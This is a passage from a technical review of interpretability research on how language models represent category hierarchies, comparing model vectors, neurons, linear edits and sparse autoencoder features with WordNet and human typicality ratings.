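Their network is given the properties of each item, while a language model learns only from predicting the next word. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the argument to language models. They use a table of which words ever follow each context, and show that, under simplifying assumptions, a model learns the distinctions with the largest singular values first. They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …". By the 20th pass through the data, it had learned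 to distinguish animals from plants. Narrower groups, such as organisms that live in water, emerged between the 40th and 200th passes.

The proof that a model learns its largest distinctions first uses squared error instead of the usual training objective. The accompanying account of the final vectors assumes at least as many dimensions as words, and Gemma has far fewer. The sentences about organisms also leave little to learn except biology. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis used samples of children's stories and Wikipedia text, the leading directions made sense mostly in combination, and the groups they defined were mainly grammatical, such as past-tense verbs and proper names. A model that learns in this order may therefore start with grammar and learn WordNet's broadest categories later.

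Research on larger models has measured when categories emerge during training, but not yet the order in which the levels of the hierarchy emerge. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simple classifier could recognise 35 broad WordNet categories from the unembedding vectors of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using published copies saved throughout training. Median accuracy was at chance before training and 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through. Keeping variants such as *dog* and *Dog* in the same half of the test lowered the final figure only to 84%, so in Pythia, at least, spelling variants explain little of the result.

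All 35 categories are broad, so this doesn't show whether *animal* becomes recognisable before *mammal*. He and colleagues also found that the output layer can lag behind the rest of the model. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the final activations already distinguished singular from plural subjects at step 512, but the model still chose between verb forms such as *is* and *are* no better than chance. Studies that use only a model's predictions to date when it learns each distinction, such as Zhao and Thrampoulidis's transformer experiment, may partly be measuring the order in which the output layer learns to express those distinctions.

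## Model categories compared with people's own judgments

People rate a robin as a much better example of a bird than a penguin. Psychologists call this difference typicality, and dictionary taxonomies such as WordNet don't record it. A model could therefore match WordNet well and still organise its categories quite differently from a person.

### How people sort things

Much of the evidence on how people judge categories comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who collected typicality ratings in the 1970s. Her subjects rated an orange as a very good example of a fruit and a squash as a poor one. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found that people disagreed about whether borderline cases belonged to a category at all, and that some changed their own answers between sessions. WordNet, by contrast, records only whether a link between two concepts exists.

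People also favour a middle level of generality, which Rosch named the basic level. Most people who see a spotted dog will call it a dog, not an animal or a dalmatian. In experiments that Rosch and her colleagues published in 1976, people could list very few features that all furniture shares, many that all chairs share, and hardly any additional ones for kitchen chairs. The word *chair* therefore conveys much more than *furniture* and almost as much as *kitchen chair*.

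WordNet gives no level this special status, and it contains several levels that few people use. Most people would need only one or two links to get from *dog* to *animal*, but WordNet 3.0 has seven, passing through *canine*, *carnivore*, *placental*, *mammal*, *vertebrate* and *chordate*.

Park and colleagues replaced groups such as *chordate* with ChatGPT-4's lists of mammals, birds and fish in the pictures of their simplices. They checked these lists by hand and didn't use them for their measurements. The lists probably favour typical animals, such as dogs and horses, over unusual ones such as the platypus. A manual check removes wrong entries but doesn't add missing ones, so the clusters in the pictures may look tidier than the full categories would.

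### Agreement on boundaries

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised the data from Rosch and from McCloskey and Glucksberg and compared them with the vectors of more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and bird.

The researchers first tested whether the models group the items as the psychologists had. They clustered the items' vectors with K-means, setting the number of clusters to the number of human categories. They then measured the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for identical groupings. The score averaged about 0.55 across models, using each model's best layer. The large version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which was as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. Even word2vec came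 close to the best scores of much newer models.

These scores are somewhat inflated, because Shani and colleagues picked the best of dozens of layers for each model and gave the clustering algorithm the correct number of groups. Their average of about 0.45 for the input layer is harder to trust, because none of the input-layer scores for individual datasets in the appendix is above 0.29. The appendix also lists negative values for a measure that can't be negative, so some of its columns are probably mislabelled.

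The comparison also covers only one level of categories. Each item belongs to one category, and no category belongs to a broader one, so a high score means that a model separates fruit from furniture but not that it places both under anything broader.

### Agreement on typicality

Shani and colleagues then tested whether the more typical members of a category have vectors closer to the category's name, for example whether *robin* is closer to *bird* than *penguin* is. They compared the order of these similarities with the order of people's typicality ratings, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives their results for input-layer vectors on the three sets of ratings.

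| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text half (trained to match captions with images) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Most of the models that write text, including the last two in the table, score below 0.2. The layers with the best category boundaries generally score even lower on typicality. BERT-large falls to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03 in those layers.

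The Gemma row is directly relevant to the WordNet experiments because Gemma 2B uses the same vectors for its input and output layers. Park and colleagues found directions for hundreds of WordNet categories in these vectors, but the similarity between an item's vector and its category name's vector is almost unrelated to how typical the item is. Park and colleagues whitened the vectors and Shani and colleagues did not, which may account for some of the difference. Similarity to one word is also a crude measure of closeness to a category, because *bird* has uses, as in "bird flu", that have nothing to do with how typical a robin is.

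The meaning of the correlations is also somewhat unclear. According to the caption to the published figures, higher human scores stand for *less* typical items, so a positive correlation would indicate disagreement. But the researchers treat positive correlations as agreement in the text, so they presumably reversed the scale before calculating them.

From these results Shani and colleagues argue that models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by

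L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from their category's centre),

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But the distances in the second term are distances between the *model's* vectors, and K-means chooses its clusters to make those distances small. Human categories would probably lose this comparison even if people were just as efficient, because nobody chose them to suit Llama's vectors. The low typicality correlations are better evidence of a difference between models and people.

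### Graded judgments in the middle layers

Two studies from 2026 suggest that activations contain more graded information than these correlations imply. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) examines ten moral categories, a virtue and a vice for each of five areas of morality. It builds a prototype for each category by averaging the activations for the actions that people rated most typical, then checks whether other ratings fall with distance from the prototype. The activations preserved the order of the ratings better for vices than for virtues, by 0.10 on average, and vices scored higher in 95.7% of the combinations of model and moral area. An average of typical examples is arguably a better centre for a category than the category's name, but it also gives the method an advantage, because any action included in the average will be close to it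 partly because it was included.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) uses a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales, such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard, instead of sorting them into categories. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. To get a vector for each word, the researchers averaged a model's activations over four prompts about it, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences to get a direction. A word's position along that direction was the model's rating.

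On 32 scales, the models' correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better than the 70-billion one. The scales were related to one another in much the same way in the models as in people's ratings. For example, if people tended to rate beautiful things as soft, the models' directions for those two scales tended to be similar.

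When Kozlowski and Boutyline moved the activation for a word such as *piano* along one of these directions, towards "beautiful", the models' answers about whether it was soft or hard also shifted. The size of the shift depended on how similar the beauty and softness directions were. The vectors in middle layers therefore carry a good deal of graded human judgment, and the models use at least some of it. This doesn't contradict the weak typicality results, because how soft a penguin is has no bearing on how good an example of a bird it is. The typicality test would be worth repeating with averaged activations and directions fitted from several examples, which might give higher correlations than single words did.

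### Neurons shared by *dog* and *animal*

To test for a hierarchy, researchers need both broad and narrow words. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, compared them using individual neurons, the single units whose values make up a layer's output, with a method they later named ExpertLens. It has three steps:

1. Mistral 7B, a small language model, writes 400 sentences about a concept such as *cat*. Another 1,000 sentences about other concepts serve as a contrast.
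2. The researchers rank all 1,400 sentences by how strongly a neuron responds to them. They score the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if all the *cat* sentences come first and about 0.29 if the order is random. A neuron that scores above 0.5 counts as an expert for *cat*.
3. They compare two concepts by dividing the number of experts the concepts share by the number that belong to either. If *cat* has 100 experts, *dog* has 80 and 60 belong to both, the overlap is 60 / 120 = 0.5.

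The method is fairly stable. In a pilot study, sets of experts found with different samples of sentences overlapped by about 0.8.

Fedzechkina and colleagues compared the overlaps between concepts' neurons with MEN, a dataset in which crowd workers judged how closely pairs of words are related. On 1,000 pairs, the rank correlation for the largest model was 0.79, close to the 0.84 agreement among people. Similarities between single-word vectors from the final layer never correlated with the human judgments above 0.25. That gap probably exaggerates the advantage of neurons, because the neuron measure used 400 sentences per concept, while each vector came from one word without a sentence. Shani and colleagues also found that agreement with human categories usually declines in the final layers.

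Two words can be closely related without one being a kind of the other, as *dog* and *leash* are, so a high correlation with MEN isn't evidence of a hierarchy. To test for a hierarchy, Fedzechkina and colleagues drew up ten groups of words by hand, because they often found WordNet's relationships unintuitive. Each group has one broad word and four narrower ones, such as *animal* with *dog*, *cat*, *horse* and *cheetah*. They counted how many of the experts shared by all four narrower words were also experts for the broad word. As a control, they grouped unrelated words, such as *animal* with *jacket*, *liver*, *doctor* and *red*. The table gives the results at the end of training for three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models.

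| Parameters | Correlation with MEN | Experts shared by all four narrower words | Of these, also experts for the broad word | The same share in unrelated groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.70 | 1.39% | 67% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 0.77 | 2.02% | 64% | 3% |
| 12 billion | 0.79 | 2.24% | 58% | 6% |

In the largest model, the share of a group's small core that also responds to the broad word ran from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports, with animals at 42%. If a group had 10,000 experts in total, an average core would be 224 neurons, and about 131 of those would also respond to the broad word. In groups of unrelated words, the core is only 0.01% of the experts.

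The control shows that the overlap depends on meaning, but not whether it depends specifically on the "is a kind of" relation. *Vet* or *fur* might share just as many of the core neurons as *animal* does, so comparing *animal* with those words would be more informative than comparing it with *jacket* and *liver*.

The match with human categories may also come from the wording of the sentences. Mistral's instructions included WordNet's definition of each word, and such definitions often name a broader category. The definition of *poppy*, for example, began by calling it a herb, and one of Mistral's sentences described poppies as "herbaceous plants". The instructions ruled out naming narrower types of the concept, such as dogs in sentences about animals, but allowed sentences about dogs to mention animals. A neuron that responds to little more than the word *animal* could then become an expert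 for *dog*, *cat* and *animal*. Repeating the comparison without the sentences that contain the broad word would show whether this explains the match.

Fedzechkina and colleagues also set the 500 strongest expert neurons for each concept to their usual values in sentences about that concept, then had Pythia 1B continue the phrase "Once upon a time". For nearly every concept, this made related words that hadn't appeared in the concept's own sentences more common, though the average increase was only 0.181%. One could test the hierarchy the same way by activating the expert neurons for *animal* and counting how often *dog*, *cat* and *horse* appear.

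### Model size and training time

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models organise concepts more like people do. In Pythia, the correlation with MEN hardly rises between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and the share of core neurons that respond to the broad word falls. Shani and colleagues found no effect of size on category boundaries in English, but larger models did better with the words translated into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. They suggest that small models see too little text in those languages.

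*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) finds that larger models' ratings on ten dimensions of meaning came closer to the overall structure of human ratings, although size explained only about 16% of the variation. The remaining differences were systematic. In the models' ratings, whether something is alive stood apart most clearly from the other dimensions, while in people's ratings, space did.

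The groupings form fairly early in training. In Pythia, the overlap between narrow and broad words was clearly above the control by step 36,000 of 143,000, and Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that the structure had fully emerged by then. But they published no results for the hierarchy between steps 1 and 36,000, so it could have settled much sooner, as the broad WordNet categories did in He and colleagues' small Pythia model. In OLMo 7B, another open model, Shani and colleagues found that agreement with human category boundaries rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly.

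### Matching WordNet without matching people

A model's similarity scores can match a taxonomy without matching people's judgments of typicality. Suppose the similarity to *bird* is 0.42 for *robin*, 0.45 for *sparrow*, 0.50 for *owl* and 0.55 for *penguin*, while every fish is below 0.2. These scores separate the birds from the fish, but they rank the birds in the reverse of the order most people would give.

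Part of this disagreement follows from Park and colleagues' theory, which treats every bird as equally a bird. But the scores of real held-out words scatter around the expected value of 1. Existing data could be used to test whether this scatter follows Rosch's typicality ratings, with robins scoring a little above 1 and penguins a little below. If it did, Gemma's output layer would contain both a WordNet category and a trace of typicality.

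A model can also depart from a taxonomy and still match human judgments. In the largest Pythia model, closely related narrow words such as *motorcycle* and *bicycle* shared more experts with each other than with the broad word for their group. In a taxonomy, each narrow word is closer to the broad word, which is one link away, than to its siblings, which are two links away. Yet the same measure of overlap agrees with human similarity ratings almost as well as people agree with one another. BERT's grouping of animals by land and sea is a similar case.

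Judged against people's own categories, the evidence for shared groups is still good, but there is less evidence for a shared hierarchy. Shani and colleagues tested a single level of categories. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested one step, mostly from everyday words such as *dog* and *chair* to the broad words above them. People use that step most, but it doesn't cover categories such as *mammal* or *chordate*. Neither study tested whether models favour the basic level. A study could test this by checking whether categories such as *chair* are more compact than *furniture* and more distinct from their siblings than *kitchen chair* is from its siblings.

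Human ratings come closer than WordNet to measuring plausibility, but they don't measure it directly. The people who rated robins and penguins in the 1970s were judging birds, not whether a hierarchy recovered from a model made sense.

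## Predicting and changing parent categories inside the model

A hierarchy can agree with dictionaries and people's ratings and still have no effect on what a model writes. To test for an effect, Sakata and colleagues estimated which part of a model's activation for *Osaka* points to *Japan*, replaced it with a part that points to another country, and checked whether the model's answer changed. They made these edits while the model was processing a prompt, whereas Park and colleagues could compute their steering table without any text.

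### WordNet distances in the middle layers

A model can only use information that its activations contain. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple function trained to read some property from activations. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained one to read WordNet distances. It takes the difference between the activations h₁ and h₂ for two nouns and multiplies it by a matrix B that keeps 200 directions. Training adjusts B so that

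|(h₁ − h₂)B|² ≈ number of WordNet links between the nouns.

The dataset covers 35,352 noun synsets, and the researchers tested the probe on nouns left out of its training. In the best layer, the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances was 0.29 for Pythia 1.4B and 0.41 for Llama 2 13B. The same kind of probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences much better, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. These activations therefore reflect WordNet's structure only roughly. The structure was clearest in the middle layers, so it doesn't come only from the input embeddings.

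Some of the weakness may come from the target. Orhan and colleagues question whether counting links is the right measure of distance, and whether a model needs to place *dog* and *river* as precisely as *dog* and *cat*. Shared words could instead inflate the score, because *dog* and *hunting dog*, for example, are close in WordNet and have a word in common. The researchers raised this problem for speech models, among which those trained on music or background noise scored about as well as those trained on English speech. The text models scored much higher than any of these, but shared words could have helped them too.

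Orhan and colleagues also followed the models through training and did not see categories emerge one after another, although Saxe and colleagues' theory suggests they would. Orhan and colleagues say their conclusions concern representation rather than inference. A probe can succeed because words that belong together occur together, as Nava and Wyart propose, even if no later layer uses the resulting representation.

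### From Osaka to Japan

Sakata and colleagues adapted their method from Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*. Suppose the prompt is "Osaka is part of" and the model answers "Japan". Somewhere between the two, the model's layers turn an activation for *Osaka* into an activation for *Japan*. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the researchers took the first from layer 12 and the second from layer 21. The computation in between is complicated, but they approximated it with a linear map:

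activation for the parent ≈ W × (activation for the child) + b.

Each number in the matrix W is a derivative, which measures how much one number in the parent's activation changes when one number in the child's activation changes slightly. The researchers computed these derivatives from the model itself and averaged them over eight examples. W therefore describes how the model's own layers respond to small changes, unlike an ordinary probe, which learns from labels and could pick up any property that correlates with the labels.

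The map takes child activations to parent activations, but editing *Osaka* requires a vector in the space of child activations. The researchers therefore used an approximate inverse of the map, because an exact one would magnify noise. For example, suppose activations had two numbers, and the map doubled the first and multiplied the second by 0.01. If the parent's activation minus b is (4, 0.03), the exact inverse gives (2, 3). If it is (4, 0.01), the exact inverse gives (2, 1), so a difference of 0.02 turns the vector by about 30 degrees. A low-rank inverse ignores the directions that the map shrinks almost to zero, and gives (2, 0) in both cases.

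Averaging the results for all examples with the same parent, then scaling the average to length 1, gives a vector for a concept such as "part of Japan". The inverse needs only a parent's activation, so it can also produce vectors for parents in branches that were not used to fit the map.

Sakata and colleagues fitted a separate map for each level, with one for the step from Osaka to Japan, another for Japan to Eastern Asia and a third for Eastern Asia to Asia. They did this for locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The organisms came from Park and colleagues' data, rearranged to follow the Linnaean system that biologists use. They used GPT-5 to generate the people and organisations, and kept those listed in Wikidata, a public database. They avoided taking the categories directly from Wikidata because some of its category names are rarely used elsewhere.

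They fitted the maps on some main branches and tested them on others. For locations, they fitted them on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

### Reading the parent and changing it

The accuracy test multiplies a child's activation by each parent's vector and picks the parent with the largest dot product. The causality test edits the activation for the last token of the child's name, h, at every layer:

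h becomes h + β|h| (vector for the new parent − vector for the old parent),

where β sets the strength of the edit. The edit succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

The table gives accuracy followed by causality, on examples that all four models answered correctly before any edit.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
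|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

The two scores have different baselines. Random guessing would get some parents right, especially near the top of each hierarchy, where there are only four to six to choose from. Causality would be near zero without the edits, because the models already ranked the old parent higher in these examples. A causality of 0.65 therefore means that the edits reversed about two-thirds of the models' answers, which is strong evidence that the vectors can influence the output.

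But accuracy is higher than causality in every cell, often by a wide margin. The gap is widest for organisms in Qwen3 14B, the example from the first section. For research topics, no model's causality exceeded 0.19. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations that influence Qwen3 14B's answers may not be linear.

Sakata and colleagues kept only the links that a model had identified correctly in a multiple-choice question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 90% of the places at the lowest level but only 44% of the research topics. Choosing at random among the five options would be correct about one time in five, so some of the remaining topics may have links that the model never learned. An edit can't replace a link that the model never learned, which may explain part of the low causality for topics.

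Because of this selection, the correct parent is always the one the model itself chose, so the accuracy score is also a better measure of faithfulness than a plain comparison with a taxonomy. For research topics, the parent predicted from the vectors differed from the model's own answer in 31% to 47% of cases. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because only the model chose from a short list.

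### The effect of the prompt

All these scores come from multiple-choice prompts, which contain five solved examples, an item, five possible parents, and an instruction to copy one of those parents. Sakata and colleagues also tried plain sentences, with five completed examples followed by an unfinished one such as "Osaka is part of" or "A dolphin is a". Their causality scores, averaged over the five domains, differ between the two formats.

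| Model | Causality, multiple choice | Causality, plain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.35 | 0.62 |

These averages include every link that each model answered correctly, not only the links that all four answered correctly. In Qwen3 14B, causality rose from 0.12 to 0.47 for organisms and from 0.28 to 0.78 for people. For research topics, causality ranged across the four models from 0.17 to 0.33 with multiple choice and from 0.34 to 0.60 with plain sentences.

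With plain sentences, accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.79, which eliminated the gap between predicting parent categories and changing them. Chanin and colleagues, who also tested with plain sentences, had found a similarly small gap in Llama 2 7B, with an accuracy of 0.81 and a causality of 0.78 on relations such as which country a city is in.

A list of options probably lets the model answer by comparing the item with each option instead of naming the parent from memory. If the new parent isn't on the list, the instruction to copy an option also works against the edit. Either way, the figure of 0.12 describes how Qwen3 14B behaves in one kind of exercise more than how it organises animals. The larger model still had the lowest causality with plain sentences, so something else must explain its gap of about 0.2.

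### Two simpler methods

Sakata and colleagues compared their vectors with the average activation of a parent's children and with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the widest boundary between groups. A classifier can't identify parents missing from its training data, so they trained this one on some of the test data, which gave it an advantage.

The paper's method still scored highest in every domain on both measures when Llama 3.1 8B was tested with multiple-choice questions. In the people domain, it predicted the right parent in 89% of cases, compared with 63% for the classifier and 47% for averaging. Its edits succeeded in 65% of cases, compared with 32% for the classifier and 10% for averaging.

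Qwen3 14B didn't follow this pattern. On locations with plain sentences, the linear maps predicted the right country or region 84% of the time, compared with only 43% for averaging, but edits made with averaging succeeded more often (79% versus 71%).

Edits with the linear maps failed more often than edits with simple averages, so some failures must come from the vectors and not from the model not using the hierarchy. Any low causality score in the study could therefore partly reflect the vectors. However, the averages aren't necessarily a better test of whether the model uses the hierarchy. An average over Japanese cities includes whatever else those cities share, such as the spelling of their names, so an edit that swaps averages may change more than the parent.

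### A dolphin among the fish

A hierarchy can be inconsistent even when its accuracy score is high, because each link is scored separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors correctly placed *dolphin* under *Cetacea*, the order that contains whales and dolphins, but the next step led to *fish* instead of *mammal*. Another chain put the Chinese city of Leping in India, then in Eastern Asia, which does not include India.

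Even a modest error rate per link leaves many chains with at least one error. Location chains have three links, so if each link were correct 76% of the time and errors were independent, about 44% of locations would have a fully correct chain. Errors may cluster in the same few chains, in which case the true share would be higher.

Sakata and colleagues discarded links that Llama got wrong in the multiple-choice test, so Llama had already chosen the right parent for dolphin. The error is therefore in the recovered hierarchy, which in this case describes the model less accurately than WordNet would. In the first section's invented example, by contrast, the model itself treated whales as fish, so a faithful hierarchy had to reproduce the mistake.

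The edits also change only one link at a time. If a model used its categories as a hierarchy, moving Osaka from Japan to France should also move it from Asia to Europe and make the model more likely to say that people there speak French. Similarly, after dolphins are moved from mammals to fish, the model should say that they have gills. Changing only the parent's name is weaker evidence of a hierarchy, because a model could store the fact that Osaka is in Japan without connecting it to categories above or below.

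### Two hundred dimensions

Sakata and colleagues varied the number of directions that the approximate inverse keeps to see how much of the activation space the hierarchy occupies. Accuracy and causality together were highest at around 150 to 250 directions, while these models' activations have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. They conclude that the hierarchy lies in a relatively small part of the space.

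The number of directions may partly reflect the method. Keeping too many brings back the noise that the low-rank inverse removes, which would lower the scores regardless of where the hierarchy lay. Chanin and colleagues used 192 directions for ordinary relations, including grammatical ones such as *bad* and *worst*, so a number in this range isn't specific to categories.

The relevant directions also differ by domain. When the researchers fitted a map on one domain and applied it to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. A map for locations seems able to help sort animals into their groups but unable to move them between groups. Llama 3.1 8B apparently has no single "is a kind of" direction that works for editing both cities and animals.

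Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the hierarchies have a similar shape in every domain. They treated each domain's concept vectors as points, grew a ball around each point, and recorded when clusters merged and loops appeared. The average difference was 1.88 between two domains and 4.87 between a domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews.

That comparison needs a closer control, because the concept vectors had passed through the inverse map and all had length 1, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the model's activations. This difference in processing could easily give the two sets different shapes even if neither contained a hierarchy. Putting the same words through the same maps after shuffling their parent categories would show how much of the similarity depends on the categories. Similarly, where plots show vectors for different levels lying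 apart, the separation may arise because each level had its own map.

### Why an edit can fail

An edit could fail even when the model uses the hierarchy. The success criterion is all-or-nothing, so an edit that lowers the probability of the old parent from 90% to 40% and raises that of the new one from 1% to 30% counts as a failure. The edit also changes only the last token of a name. Sakata and colleagues could not make the model treat the basketball player LeBron James as a tennis player, possibly because it still had the unedited tokens at the start of his name. The same procedure did make the model treat the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, so unedited tokens don't always prevent an edit from working.

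The choice of layers may also cause problems. Chanin and colleagues edited every layer because otherwise later words could still draw on the unedited activation from lower layers. But the vector comes from only one layer (layer 25 of 40 in Qwen3 14B) and may have a different effect in others. Editing every layer also hides which one the model relies on. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports that, for several kinds of information, the layer where a probe reads the information best differs from the layer where changing it begins to affect the output. Steering can also be weak in layers where a probe reads the information easily. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026) found this for grammatical endings, in the middle layers of models that compress their activations into fewer dimensions there.

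The vectors are estimates, and *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) warns that calculating the derivatives can add variability, which could be large with only eight examples. For each model, Sakata and colleagues chose the layers and number of directions that gave the highest average of accuracy and causality. Each model has one setting for all five domains, so that setting may suit some of them badly even if it scores well overall.

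A model may also store the parent in more than one place, so that subtracting one copy leaves the others intact. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found signs of this. They trained probes to recognise how two words are related, then switched off the sparse autoencoder features that each probe relied on most, at most 1% of the total. The signals for a broader word (*dog* to *animal*) and a narrower word (*dog* to *beagle*) were both easy to strengthen, but the broader-word signal was hard to remove, while the narrower-word signal was easy to remove. They measured these effects on the probe's decision, not the model's output, so the results are evidence that the model stores spare copies, but not that it uses them.

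Models seem not to use some of the information that probes can read. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models that process nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting. Removing the directions for either had almost no effect on the models' performance, but blocking their access to the most recent unclosed bracket ruined it. The second result makes the evidence that depth and distance go unused much stronger, because it identifies what the models relied on instead.

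In other tasks, models do rely on a hierarchy that probes can find. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models small trees of randomly numbered points and asked for the shortest path between two of them. Since the numbering was random, the models could not have learned these trees from word co-occurrence. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the researchers found six directions that tracked depth and distance in the tree. Removing these six directions lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six in which the model's activations varied most while it reasoned.

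The effect was less clear on school mathematics problems, where the hierarchy consisted of steps in the model's reasoning. Removing the distance directions lowered this model's score by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.75 for random directions. In a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. Dawes and colleagues also found that their probes recovered the trees better with more directions, but that each additional direction had less effect on the models' answers.

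## Hierarchies among sparse autoencoder features

The maps and probes in the previous section work only for parent categories that a researcher names in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their features from activations alone, as clustering does, so they could reveal a hierarchy nobody had thought of. However, under standard training, an SAE can reach a lower training loss by losing a parent category than by keeping it. Its "animal" feature may then not respond to dogs, even if the model's activations represent every dog as an animal.

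### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers, a, which has one entry for each feature and consists mostly of zeros. Its decoder multiplies each entry by a fixed vector for that feature and adds up the results, which gives x̂, an approximation of x. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the standard version as

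a = max(0, W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise the loss

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of a).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder vector at 1. Otherwise the network could lengthen the vectors and shrink the entries of a, which would lower the penalty without making fewer features active. A common variant, the Top-K SAE, has no activity penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

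In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 24,576 features on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose activations have 768 numbers. Most of their SAEs had between 32 and 80 features active at a time.

Training does not specify what an SAE's features mean, so researchers work that out afterwards from the text that activates each feature most. To find a hierarchy, they usually look for pairs in which one feature is active nearly every time the other is. Zhang and colleagues treat a feature as the set of inputs that activate it, so a hierarchy consists of sets that contain other sets. They point out that such a hierarchy need not follow human meanings.

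### Why "animal" can fall silent on dogs

Suppose a model represents a dog as the sum of two vectors, (1, 0) for "animal" and (0, 1) for "dog". The activation is then (1, 1) for a dog and (1, 0) for any other animal. An SAE with one feature for each vector reconstructs the dog activation perfectly by setting both features to 1, for a total feature activation of 2.

But the second feature could have the decoder vector (0.71, 0.71), which merges "animal" with "dog". Setting that feature to 1.41 reconstructs the dog perfectly without the "animal" feature.

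| Input | Version | "Animal" feature | "Dog" feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Separate features | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog | Merged feature | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Another animal | Either | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both versions reconstruct every input without error, but the merged version has a lower penalty. The encoder can produce the merged version by computing the "animal" entry as the first number of the activation minus the second. This gives 1 for other animals and 1 − 1 = 0 for dogs. In a Top-K SAE, the merged version uses one of the k places instead of two, leaving a place for another feature. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *C²R* that transferring any part of a parent's direction to the child lowers the penalty.

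The language model is the same in both versions. Its activation for *dog* still contains the "animal" direction, which a later layer could use. A researcher who looked only at the merged features might nevertheless conclude that the model doesn't treat dogs as animals. Comparing the features with WordNet would reveal the missing link, but not whether it was missing from the model or only from the SAE.

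### Splitting and absorption

Researchers call this failure feature absorption. The general feature exists, but it fails to activate on some relevant inputs because more specific features activate instead. A hierarchy recovered from the SAE would then have the parent category but lack some of the links to its children. In feature splitting, the general feature may not exist at all, so the hierarchy would lack the parent category. Jin and colleagues give the example of a "mathematics" feature that splits into separate features for algebra, geometry and so on.

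David Chanin led a 2024 study that measured absorption using the first letters of words. First letters are unambiguous and form a simple hierarchy, with "starts with S" as the parent and features for single words such as *short* as the children. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise the letter from the model's activation and identified the SAE feature that best matched the probe. They then looked for words where the probe was correct but that feature did not activate, and a more specific feature supplied the letter's direction instead.

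A "starts with S" feature might miss *short* and *small* in this way. Jin and colleagues report that the study found absorption in hundreds of SAEs. Making an SAE larger doesn't solve the problem, and Cao and colleagues note that it makes splitting worse.

The later designs in this section were mostly scored with versions of the same first-letter test. These scores measure absorption only in spelling features, and nobody knows whether features for categories such as *animal* have gaps at similar rates.

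### Changing the loss

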